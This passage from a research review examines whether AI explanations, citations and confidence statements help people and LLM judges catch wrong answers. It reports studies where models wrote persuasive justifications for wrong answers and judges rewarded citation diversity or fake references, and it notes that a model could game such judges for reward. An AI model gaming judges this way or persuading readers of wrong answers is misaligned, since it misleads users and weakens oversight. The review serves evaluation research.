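A simple inequality makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose a reader leans toward accepting an answer, thinks it is right with probability p, and gets a reward B for a correct verdict. Checking it properly raises the expected reward from pB to B, so it is worth the effort only if

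(1 − p) × B > cost of checking

In the exam study, B was 25 cents, so a reader who thought an answer to a very hard physics problem was 60% likely to be right stood to gain 10 cents by checking it. At 90%, the gain would be 2.5 cents.

An explanation may make checking easier, as the highlighted line does, and then more people check. It may also raise p, the reader's confidence that the answer is right, because it sounds competent. Fewer people then check, since there seems to be less to gain, and they rely on the explanation instead. Even diligent, rational readers can do this if they mistakenly believe that good-sounding reasoning is strong evidence of a right answer.

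Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science, which makes an answer easier to check than to find. For example, coloring a large network with three colors so that no neighbors match can take an exponential search, but checking a proposed coloring only requires looking at each link once.

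Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in only five, and in all five the human and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three the team also did better without explanations. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations counted as verifiable.

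In their account, verification can work in one direction only. A legal path proves that a maze has an exit, but an illegal path doesn't prove that there is none. Verification also depends on the question. To decide which of three exits is nearest, a person needs the shortest path to each, not just a correct path to one. It also depends on the reader, who has to know what a valid step looks like.

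That last condition explains much of the exam study's result. A mathematician can use a worked solution to an integral to verify the answer fairly well, because she can check each line faster than she could solve the problem. Palod and colleagues chose people who could not do this reliably. Among participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone and 59% with the trace. The trace helped them somewhat, perhaps because they could follow parts of it, but they could not check all of it for errors.

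The researchers designed the maze experiments so that every wrong answer came with a visible fault, but a model's prose may contain no such fault. Fok and Weld use "plausible but wrong" for cases where an AI reaches a bad decision for a credible reason. Their example is a program that calls a film review positive and highlights sentences praising the special effects. Those sentences are positive, but the reviewer's overall verdict, at the end, is that the film was terrible, and a person who looks only at the highlighted text will miss it.

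Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's usefulness depends on whether the reader can check it, more than on whether it is a true record of how the model got its answer. The table from the exam study is at least compatible with this, since R1's trace and V3's one-sided justification moved people's thresholds by almost the same amount despite their quite different origins.

The account explains the results for the structured trace less well. Schröppel tried to reduce the effort of checking, and participants did find the structured trace easier to use. If ease of use measured that effort, they should have caught more errors. Perhaps the argument felt easier to follow, but checking it still meant reading three times as much text and comparing each premise with the original question. If so, people's reports of how easy an explanation is to use are a poor guide to the effort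 of checking it, and an experimenter would do better to measure how long checking takes.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports interviews about how people diagnose errors in reasoning traces. Participants said the traces were too long and repetitive, and they struggled to connect premises to conclusions when a model backtracked or corrected itself. Some read only the initial plan, and others went straight to the key assumptions. To check whether a step was true, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

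## The same explanations rated by people and by models

Developers often ask a model to rate the quality of an explanation. The rating predicts the explanation's value to a person only if the model rates explanations roughly as people do, and if people's ratings go up when an explanation helps them and down when it misleads them. The helpfulness ratings in Palod and colleagues' exam study showed no sign of rising and falling this way.

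A developer can also ask the model to predict an outcome, such as whether someone who acts on the explanation will get what they want. The two kinds of question can produce very different results.

### Explanations written only for wrong answers

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of human and model ratings in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*. For each of 500 commonsense multiple-choice questions, they picked the second-best answer and told a model to convince an audience that this answer was definitely correct. Crowd workers rated how convincing the answer was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation.

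After workers read GPT-4's explanations, their average rating of the answers rose from 2.96 to 3.53. The rise was only from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude's explanations and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's larger increase doesn't show that it was the most persuasive, because its readers rated the answers much lower before reading the explanations and still gave the lowest ratings afterwards. This initial gap is larger than any of the increases, so much of it probably reflects who happened to be rating.

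Three open models rated the same material. Vicuna-33B's average rose from 1.64 to 3.01 and WizardLM-70B's from 3.35 to 3.70, while Mixtral-8x7B's barely changed (2.61 to 2.59). Two of the three averages moved in the same direction as people's, but none of the models' ratings correlated significantly with the workers' ratings of individual items. The lack of correlation is partly noise, because the workers agreed poorly with each other. On one set of items from another dataset, Mixtral gave every explained answer a 3. All three models are far weaker than current judges.

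A more lasting problem is that the test, like JUPE's easy set, contained no right answers, so it can't show whether d' changed. For the invented reader from earlier, a persuasive explanation raises acceptance of wrong answers from 30% to 49%. If the reader still accepts 70% of right answers, d' falls from 1.05 to 0.55. If the reader now accepts 85% of them, d' stays at about 1.05, and at 95% it rises to 1.67, about as good as with the informative explanation.

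Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly before seeing a justification. They then show the rater the justification and average the rater's new accuracy over the four groups, weighting each equally. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, and so does one whose verdicts never change. To score higher, a rater who has seen the justification has to correct wrong verdicts at a higher rate than they reverse correct ones.

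### Three questions about one explanation

A family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies it. A model correctly explains that the agency denied the application because of the assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will turn it down again because of the home.

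This example comes from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, November 2026), a study of explanations that 20 models wrote for denied requests. The requests fell under seven sets of rules, for things like food assistance, student aid and access to documents. Each independent reason for a denial is a set of facts enough to block the request. An explanation can lead to approval only if the facts it cites include at least one changeable fact from every such set. Arunkumar calls this property recourse validity, and a program can check it exactly because the rules are available as code.

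Three LLM judges each read 2,800 explanations of denials, along with the rules and the case. They gave three ratings from 1 to 5:

- whether the reasons in the explanation were true
- whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons
- how good the explanation was overall for the person whose request had failed

The table compares the ratings with the exact check, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen valid explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Unlike a catch rate, AUROC doesn't depend on the judge's cutoff for accepting an explanation.

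| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC of correctness rating | AUROC of outcome rating | AUROC of quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Luna read the same explanations both times, but its AUROC was 0.62 in one case and 0.97 in the other. If the ratings follow the normal curves of signal detection theory, these scores correspond to a d' of about 0.4 and about 2.7.

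The correctness question did badly mainly because correctness didn't predict whether advice was useful. Arunkumar also computed whether each explanation named a reason that had really caused the denial, and this exact check had an AUROC of 0.49, so even a perfect judge of correctness would have been no better than chance at spotting useless advice. Correctness was a good guide only where naming one reason was enough. For denials with a single reason, the exact check reached 0.93 on explanations by the smaller models. The judges' correctness ratings also barely tracked the exact check.

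The outcome question works better because the judge has to consider what would happen next, and the prompt contains the rules it needs. But the judge must still be able to work out the outcome. Qwen3.8-27B did worse on the outcome question than on the quality question, and a developer without the exact check could not have known that this judge was the weak one.

The quality ratings did surprisingly well, partly because the judges rated quality just after considering the outcome in the same prompt. When Luna got each question in a separate call, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on the same explanations, while its AUROC for the outcome stayed at about 0.97. Some of the remaining performance may reflect a preference for fuller explanations, since counting the facts an explanation cites gives an AUROC of 0.75. A quality score that predicts usefulness well when it follows an outcome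 question can therefore predict it less well when another developer uses the quality question alone.

For error detection, the equivalent would be to ask a judge whether a reader would reject a wrong answer after reading its explanation. The reader's reaction is harder to predict than a housing decision because no rules in the prompt determine it. JUPE showed that asking the judge directly whether the answer is correct doesn't solve the problem either.

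Recourse validity is also a generous standard for advice, because it counts an explanation as valid if some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation suggests a different change. When 13 of the models wrote for the person who had made the request, between 37% and 95% of their explanations were valid, but following the advice as written worked in only 8% to 56% of cases. No person tried to follow the advice. Arunkumar tested simulated readers, but says they are not evidence about how people act on explanations.

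### Highly rated explanations with models as readers

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether highly rated explanations help with five tasks. Two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, made all 2,730 judgments, standing in for readers without technical training.

The explanations were about forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. A statistical model made each forecast, a method called SHAP calculated how much each input had contributed to it, and GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 turned the numbers into a short text. In an earlier study, texts these two models wrote in the same way averaged 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 on qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

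The texts did not clearly improve accuracy on any task. The judges were right about how far off a forecast was 39% of the time with the text and 42% of the time with the same numbers but no text. They were right about how the forecast would change if the inputs did 58% of the time with the text and 53% without. The intervals are wide. On the second task, the text could have done anything from lowering the odds of a correct answer by a fifth to more than doubling them, so a useful benefit is still possible. Every text came from a highly rated method, so the study can't show whether texts with lower ratings would have helped less.

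In another test, some of the judges read a text about the wrong week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raises confidence whatever it contains. They may well be right, but both increases are small, and the one for the wrong text narrowly misses significance (p = 0.051).

The largest effect came from a test of unreliable forecasts. The researchers lowered the household's recent consumption figures in cold weeks and raised them in warm ones, then had the judges classify each forecast as reliable or unreliable. The d' and c below are calculated from the published rates, treating "reliable" as acceptance.

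| Condition | Normal forecasts called reliable | Altered forecasts called unreliable (catch rate) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 95.0% | 30.0% | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| With text | 98.3% | 15.0% | 1.09 | −1.58 |

The catch rate halved, but d' hardly changed. As in JUPE, the main change was a lower c. Lukassen and colleagues instead describe the result as a reduced ability to flag unreliable predictions. The estimate of d' is rough because the judges called very few normal forecasts unreliable (6 of 120 without the text and 4 of 240 with it), and the true change in d' could be 0.6 or more in either direction.

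The researchers think the effect could be larger in people, who may be more susceptible to fluent text, and they call for human studies. Their results cover only model readers. Explanations from a method that scored well for quality did not measurably help these readers and made them less likely to notice bad forecasts.

### People and models side by side

Zhu and colleagues showed 19 undergraduates and three small commercial models answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with a justification. With about 150 judgments in each condition, this difference could easily be chance. Models that had to respond immediately were right 55.0% of the time with the answer alone and 84.8% with a justification.

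The models' starting figure of 55% was low because the researchers chose the 40 problems so that the models' immediate verdicts had been wrong on about half of them. When the models could write a short passage of reasoning first, they scored 85.0% without any justification, so the justification seems mostly to have stood in for reasoning that they otherwise had no room to do. These results therefore don't show that justifications are far more useful to models than to people.

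Zhu and colleagues also report that the models' verdicts agreed fairly well with the students', so they use models in place of people in the rest of the paper. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 when both saw the justification. But two raters who are each right more than 80% of the time will often agree, even if they make different mistakes. If the students' and models' mistakes had been unrelated but occurred at these rates, and each group had accepted about half the answers, kappa would have been about 0.43. For models that reasoned first and saw no justification, the same calculation gives 0.47, and the actual kappa was 0.48. Agreement at this level is very weak evidence about whether people and models fall for the same explanations.

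In another performance study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then guessed how it would answer a related question. They guessed again with GPT-4's explanation in front of them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct guesses in 700, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of the added confidence could come from considering the same question a second time.

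The model judges gained far more from explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for the stronger judge and 31 for the weaker one. Some of this may be because the judges could apparently decline to guess, and explanations made them more willing to try. On the questions people also answered, a judge's prediction matched the human one about 60% of the time, with or without the explanation, compared with 50% for coin flips. A developer who used the judges to estimate how much these explanations help people would have overestimated the benefit several times over.

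The participants' comments show one way an explanation can mislead. GPT-4 had explained an answer about mail carriers by comparing their job with more dangerous ones. One participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one. The comparison sounded relevant but didn't determine GPT-4's next answer.

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B to classify iris flowers from four measurements, with one of two kinds of explanation or none. They collected ratings as well as measuring accuracy, and all three groups gave lower ratings when there was no explanation. Having an explanation also made a significant difference to accuracy for people and Mistral, but not for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o rated the explanations as much more useful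 than no explanation. Its ratings evidently reflected the presence of an explanation, whether or not it changed GPT-4o's decisions. Every explanation pointed to the correct flower, so anyone who followed them blindly would have scored perfectly, and the study can't show whether anyone would have caught a wrong one.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons, with 216 participants and 14 models, but it measured only ratings. The participants and models rated explanations of film recommendations on six statements, including that the explanation would help the reader identify wrong recommendations. This statement is about as close as a rating can get to a catch rate, and people and models differed most on it. People gave it their highest average rating, 3.78 out of 5, while the models' average,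 over a larger set of explanations, was below 3. People who rated an explanation highly on the other statements also tended to say that it would help them spot errors, whereas the models' ratings on this statement were largely unrelated to their other ratings.

The models' lower ratings look more sensible given which explanations people liked. People gave their highest ratings to explanations written without knowledge of the user's viewing history or how the system had chosen the film, and these often invented preferences for the user. They gave their lowest ratings to explanations that stated the system's actual reason in about one sentence. Models also rated those lowest, and both groups gave higher ratings to longer and more difficult texts. But the participants were judging recommendations for somebody else, and might have noticed invented preferences more easily if the films had been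 recommended to them.

Ratings and performance sometimes agree. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Of four kinds of support, people rated a language model's explanations highest for clarity, understanding and trust. These explanations also led to the highest accuracy, 72.5%, compared with 48.5% when people saw only the AI's prediction. People recovered from more of the AI's mistakes with them than with any other support, though still only 47.5%. The explanations may have helped because an LSAT question usually contains the argument that a reader needs to check, which fits Fok and Weld's account of when explanations help.

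## Citations: what judges reward and what readers check

The evidence behind a citation is in another document, unlike the argument in an LSAT question, which is on the page. To check a citation, a reader has to open the source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. A judge without web access can't do this, but it can still prefer an answer because of how the references look.

### Preferences over cited answers

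*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) compared how people and LLM judges choose between two cited answers to the same scientific question. It used 12,249 pairs from SciArena (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a platform where researchers vote on answers. Another 169 pairs came from ResearchQA, where 31 annotators with PhD-level training compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

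The voters could open the cited sources, though how often they did is unknown. The four judges could not open them, although their prompt asked them to assess "appropriate use of citations". Llama 3.3-70B, Gemma 3-27B and Qwen3-30B were general-purpose models, and Skywork-Critic-70B was a trained reward model. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

Simply comparing the citations of winning and losing answers would be misleading. If a strong model happens to cite many different papers, for example, its wins will make variety look attractive even if voters care only about the content. Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that allows for such differences between groups. In simplified form, it predicts the log-odds that answer A beats answer B:

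log-odds(A wins) = starting point + sum of [weight × (A's feature − B's feature)]

For SciArena, the starting point depends on which models wrote the answers and the type of question. The features include an answer's length and how much of its content the other answer lacks. Each feature's weight is its average effect, but the effect can also vary between subjects or pairs of models.

Two of the citation features are easy to confuse. Citation count is the total number of citations, including repeats. Citation diversity measures how evenly they are spread over different sources:

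diversity = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of citations that go to each source. Four citations to four papers score 2. If three of the four go to one paper, the score is 0.81, and if all four do, it is 0.

For SciArena, the table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Evaluator | Citation diversity | Citation count | Length | Unique content |
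|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4 | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4 | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 | +9.2 |

People slightly preferred more diverse citations, though the 95% interval for this effect (0.1 to 3.5) barely excludes zero. The automated judges' preference was about three to four times as strong. The judges differed on citation count. Skywork penalized extra citations heavily and Llama penalized them mildly, while the effects for Gemma and Qwen could be zero.

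The model holds diversity constant, so an answer with more citations but the same diversity mostly cites the same papers again. Adding a new paper would normally raise both measures, so the negative effect of count does not mean that people wanted fewer sources.

The ResearchQA results make it harder to say that judges care more about diversity than people do. One standard deviation of diversity was worth 11.7 points with people, compared with 7.8 for Llama and 8.8 for Gemma, and the effects for Qwen and Skywork were not significant. With so few pairs, the interval for people runs from 5 to 18 points. Every pair also compared the same two models, and the regression has no term for which model wrote which answer. If people preferred one model's answers overall, the regression could attribute that preference to any feature more common in those answers. That might help explain why length was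 worth 21 points with these voters and nothing with SciArena's.

People did penalize one visible fault that the judges seem to have ignored. Some ResearchQA answers had numbered citations with no matching entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cited. People marked an answer down 10 points for each additional standard deviation of these mismatches, while no judge's assessment shifted by a comparable amount.

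The reference list did affect the judges' preferences, however. Hou and colleagues changed the list under one of the two answers and left the answer's text alone. Scrambling the words of the titles or giving papers false dates lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title linked to a different paper, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. A reader who clicked the links would notice the swap almost at once, but could easily miss it otherwise.

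These findings are correlations, except for those from the altered lists. Hou and colleagues also left out ties and pairs that voters had marked as both bad. In the SciArena data described by Zhao and colleagues, "both bad" accounts for 587 of 20,832 votes, and it is the only option that lets voters reject an answer outright. Still, if diversity itself influences these judges, a model trained on their verdicts could raise its reward by spreading its citations over more papers, whether or not those papers supported its claims.

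### Earlier tests with false authority

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested people and LLM judges in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, including by adding fake references to answers. Both were vulnerable to this sort of manipulation, to varying degrees. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) summarizes their finding about LLM judges as treating references as evidence of quality, even when they are irrelevant or useless. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adopted their method for a wider set of tests, using book citations, website references and quotations from famous people.

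Later results were mixed. *Style Outweighs Substance* describes two attempts to make GPT-4o mini favor answers by adding references. The first added a list of real, reputable works on the general topic to the end of each answer. The second imitated GPT-4's own answers to choose more relevant references and spread them through the text. Neither worked, so judges do not necessarily favor an answer because it has references.

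*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested judges that reason before giving a verdict by adding false appeals to authority to wrong answers. On questions of preference, the judges' accuracy held fairly steady, and on one dataset it rose by 8%, perhaps because the appeal to authority made them check again. They were more easily misled on factual questions. In one chemistry example, DeepSeek R1 first judged correctly, then reversed its verdict because of cited misinformation. This is worrying for error detection because people most need reliable citations on factual questions.

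### Why two groups of voters disagree

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from a much broader public. People around the world asked their own questions and compared answers from two models that could search the web. They preferred answers with more citations. The coefficient was 0.209, so a one-unit increase on the study's scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. On SciArena, Zhao and colleagues found a coefficient of only 0.039, which corresponds to about 51%.

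The two groups also differed on whether the sources had to support the answer. In both studies, a language model labeled citations by whether the source supported the claim.

| Type of citation | Search Arena users | SciArena researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 | −0.154 (merged with contradicting) |
| Contradicts the claim | no significant effect | −0.154 (merged with irrelevant) |

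Search Arena's users therefore favored irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues found that the irrelevant ones were often close to the subject. For example, the source covered a related topic, or the answer drew an inference that the page didn't quite make. A user who didn't open the page would probably see nothing wrong. The lack of a penalty for citations that contradict the claim is more troubling, because those pages could expose the error. But the analysis covers only about 800 conversations, which may include too few contradictions to detect a penalty.

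The simplest explanation for the difference is expertise. The first 102 SciArena voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. A researcher may recognize a cited paper and know without opening it that it is about something else. Researchers may also be more used to checking references.

The platforms differ in other ways that could produce much of the same result. On SciArena, both models receive the same retrieved papers, so an answer with more citations does not reflect a more thorough search. On Search Arena, each system does its own searching. Systems that bring more web material into the answer cite more sources, and in one comparison the version with more material also won more often. Search Arena users may have been rewarding better-researched answers rather than the citations themselves.

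Presentation matters as well. SciArena strips out formatting and puts citations in a standard place, and its voters preferred long answers less strongly than Search Arena's did (0.141 against 0.334). Longer answers contain more claims and so tend to have more citations of every kind, which could inflate both of Search Arena's coefficients. Zhao and colleagues also merged irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so the negative coefficient for researchers could come partly from contradictions.

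The −3.5 points that Hou and colleagues found for people on SciArena are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' small positive coefficient, because Zhao and colleagues did not control for diversity and their count includes new sources as well as repeated ones. Neither figure is directly comparable to Search Arena's, and nobody has shown the same answers to SciArena and Search Arena voters. Doing so, and recording which sources each group opened, would show how much of the difference comes from expertise.

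### Citations that few people open

Experiments can separate the effect of a citation from the quality of the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked about 300 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 generated the answers, which were cut to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. The researchers found citations by entering each finished answer into a search engine, so even the valid citations were not the answer's original sources. Other participants got random citations taken from someone else's questions.

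People trusted answers more when they had citations. One citation raised trust about as much as five, and people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust compared with none, but the increase disappeared when people checked them. Trust averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations participants had checked and 7.73 for answers with no citations. This difference is not significant, and the published test implies an interval for the difference from about −0.6 to +0.2.

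Participants checked 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%, even though "checking" meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. People can often tell from the address that a link was taken from an unrelated question, but not whether a plausible page supports the claim. We also can't tell whether checking lowered trust, since people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. The study did not ask people to judge whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't measure how often they caught errors.

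False citations that fit the topic may be harder to notice. In a preregistered experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) gave 4,927 people in the United States AI search results on subjects such as vaccines and inflation, with or without reference links. Some links were valid and others were invented, broken or otherwise invalid. The links raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and their validity made no difference. Ding and colleagues did find a difference, perhaps because their random links looked wrong at a glance, while an invented link can look right until someone clicks it.

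Li and Aral also found that people shown reference links clicked more and spent longer on the results, so links do encourage some inspection. But participants who trusted the AI results more spent less time on them, even though they clicked more often. Clicks are therefore a poor measure of how carefully someone read the source.

People say they check more often than these figures suggest. In a US survey from May 2025, about three quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). This can be consistent with a 9.8% checking rate per answer. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, and someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they check sometimes. Many people also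 check by searching elsewhere, which a count of clicks would miss.

The effect of sources on first impressions may not last. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested source and confidence indicators on 5,151 people in *When Should I Trust This?*. The indicators had small effects on how people saw a chatbot's answer, and those effects vanished once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Outside an experiment, people often have to act before they know whether an answer is correct.

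### Sources and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how often people accepted wrong answers, which the trust studies had not done. Their 308 participants each answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with the help of a fictional model called Theta. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both an explanation and sources. Each participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

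The researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend, and it then wrote the explanations. The sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. All the sources were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate.

The d' and c below are calculated from the published accuracy rates. The last column gives participants' average rating, from 1 to 7, of how well the response justified a wrong answer.

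| Response contained | Right answers accepted | Catch rate | d' | c | Justification rating for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 5.44 |

Two of the d' values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The false answer often sounded more plausible than the true one.

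Explanations alone made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Most of the change was in c, and the small gain in d' could easily be due to chance. Sources alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. They left c almost unchanged and raised d' by 0.49, with an interval from about 0.2 to 0.8 if we treat every judgment as independent. Unlike the mismatched text in JUPE, the sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

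Adding an explanation to the sources lowered the catch rate from 31.8% to 23.1%, undoing most of the gain. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') hardly changed, so the explanation mainly made them more willing to accept answers. Still, at these rates, sources with an explanation give higher overall accuracy than sources alone whenever the model is right more than about 57% of the time.

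Participants thought explanations justified the wrong answers much better than sources did, yet they caught nearly twice as many errors with sources. A judge or reward model that learned to predict these ratings would score explanations higher, even though people missed more errors with them.

Three of the twelve explanations written for wrong answers exposed the error by contradicting themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People caught 30.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were inconsistent and 16.7% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three questions had inconsistent explanations, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

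Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. Overall, participants clicked on at least one in 26% of the cases where sources were available. In an earlier part of the study, where 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, the rate was 64%, perhaps because a researcher was watching or because they could ask the model follow-up questions.

| What people did with the sources | Right answers accepted | Catch rate |
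|---|---|---|
| No sources available | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources available, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

The researchers randomly assigned whether people saw sources, so the overall benefit of having sources is a causal effect. But participants chose whether to click, and more careful people may both click more and judge better. Comparing people who clicked with those who didn't therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of opening a source.

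Even so, people who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. A source can be relevant without settling the question. For the claim about Brazil, the sources included general population pages, where a reader would have to find two numbers and divide them. People spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source, compared with 1.08 when they didn't, and the account in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit predicts that many won't bother. A link to the exact passage would reduce that effort, though Kim and colleagues did not test one.

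Better sources can help only if people open them. Participants opened a source for a quarter of the wrong answers. If every opened source had exposed the error, and participants had caught 19.5% of the remaining errors, the rate without sources, they would have caught about 40% of all errors. At the 9.8% checking rate in Ding and colleagues' study, the same calculation gives about 27%.

A citation can help a reader catch an error only if the reader opens the source and the source either conflicts with the claim or visibly fails to support it. A page that supports a different sentence in the answer, or is only about the same subject, gives the reader no reason to reject a false claim and may make it more believable.

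The same is true of a judge. Hou and colleagues suggest giving judges tools to open the cited documents, which would at least let them compare each claim with its source. But a model that learned to satisfy such a judge would help readers only if its citations also pointed to the relevant passage, since few readers will search a long document for it.

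## Confidence statements: judges' scores and users' reliance

Readers can notice the words "I'm not sure, but" in front of an answer without opening a source, so confidence statements could help them catch errors they would miss because checking is too much work. This can only happen if the model hedges more on wrong answers than on right ones, and keeps doing so after training against a judge.

### Calibrated confidence and sounding sure

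A confidence statement is calibrated if it matches how often the answers that carry it are right:

P(answer is right | stated confidence is q) = q

If a model's stated confidence is accurate, about 80% of the answers it marks "80% sure" should be right. To check this, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's figure with the share of its answers that are right. If a statement's wording is unrelated to whether the answer is right, the statement only sounds sure. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their reasoning, regardless of the quality of the explanation.

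Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence statement useful. If a model is right 80% of the time and marks every answer "80% sure", it is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from the label which answers are wrong.

Confidence labels that vary between answers help, but only up to a point. Suppose a calibrated model marks 100 answers "80% sure" and another 100 "20% sure". A reader who knows nothing about the subject accepts 90% of the first group and 30% of the second.

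| Label | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sure | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 0 |
| 20% sure | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 0 |
| All answers | 78 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.97 |

Over the whole set, the labels raise her d' from 0 to 0.97, and she catches 58 of the 100 errors. Within each group she accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, because they all carry the same label. She misses 18 of the 20 errors marked "80% sure". If she instead rejected half of that group at random, she would catch 10 of the errors but also reject 40 right answers. To do better, she needs something that differs between right and wrong answers with the same label, such as a step she can check or a source that contradicts the claim.

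If training removed the labels and she accepted every answer as readily as she accepts those in the high group, her catch rate would fall from 58% to 10%.

### How hedging changes a judge's verdict

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that varies only how confident an answer sounds. GPT-4o added common phrases of doubt ("I'm not sure") or certainty ("very confidently") to existing answers, and people checked the results. The judges saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to grade. Since the reference shows whether the answer is right, the added phrases should not affect the grade.

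The table shows verdicts on 844 right and 156 wrong answers by GPT-4, first without a hedge and then with one. The d' and c values are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Catch rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 46.8% → 87.2% | 1.56 → 1.08 | −0.86 → 0.60 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 67.9% → 76.2% | 2.09 → 2.10 | −0.58 → −0.34 |
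| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 85.3% → 89.8% | 1.99 → 2.02 | 0.06 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 91.7% → 88.5% | 2.49 → 2.40 | 0.14 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 88.6% | 2.37 → 1.84 | −0.27 → 0.29 |

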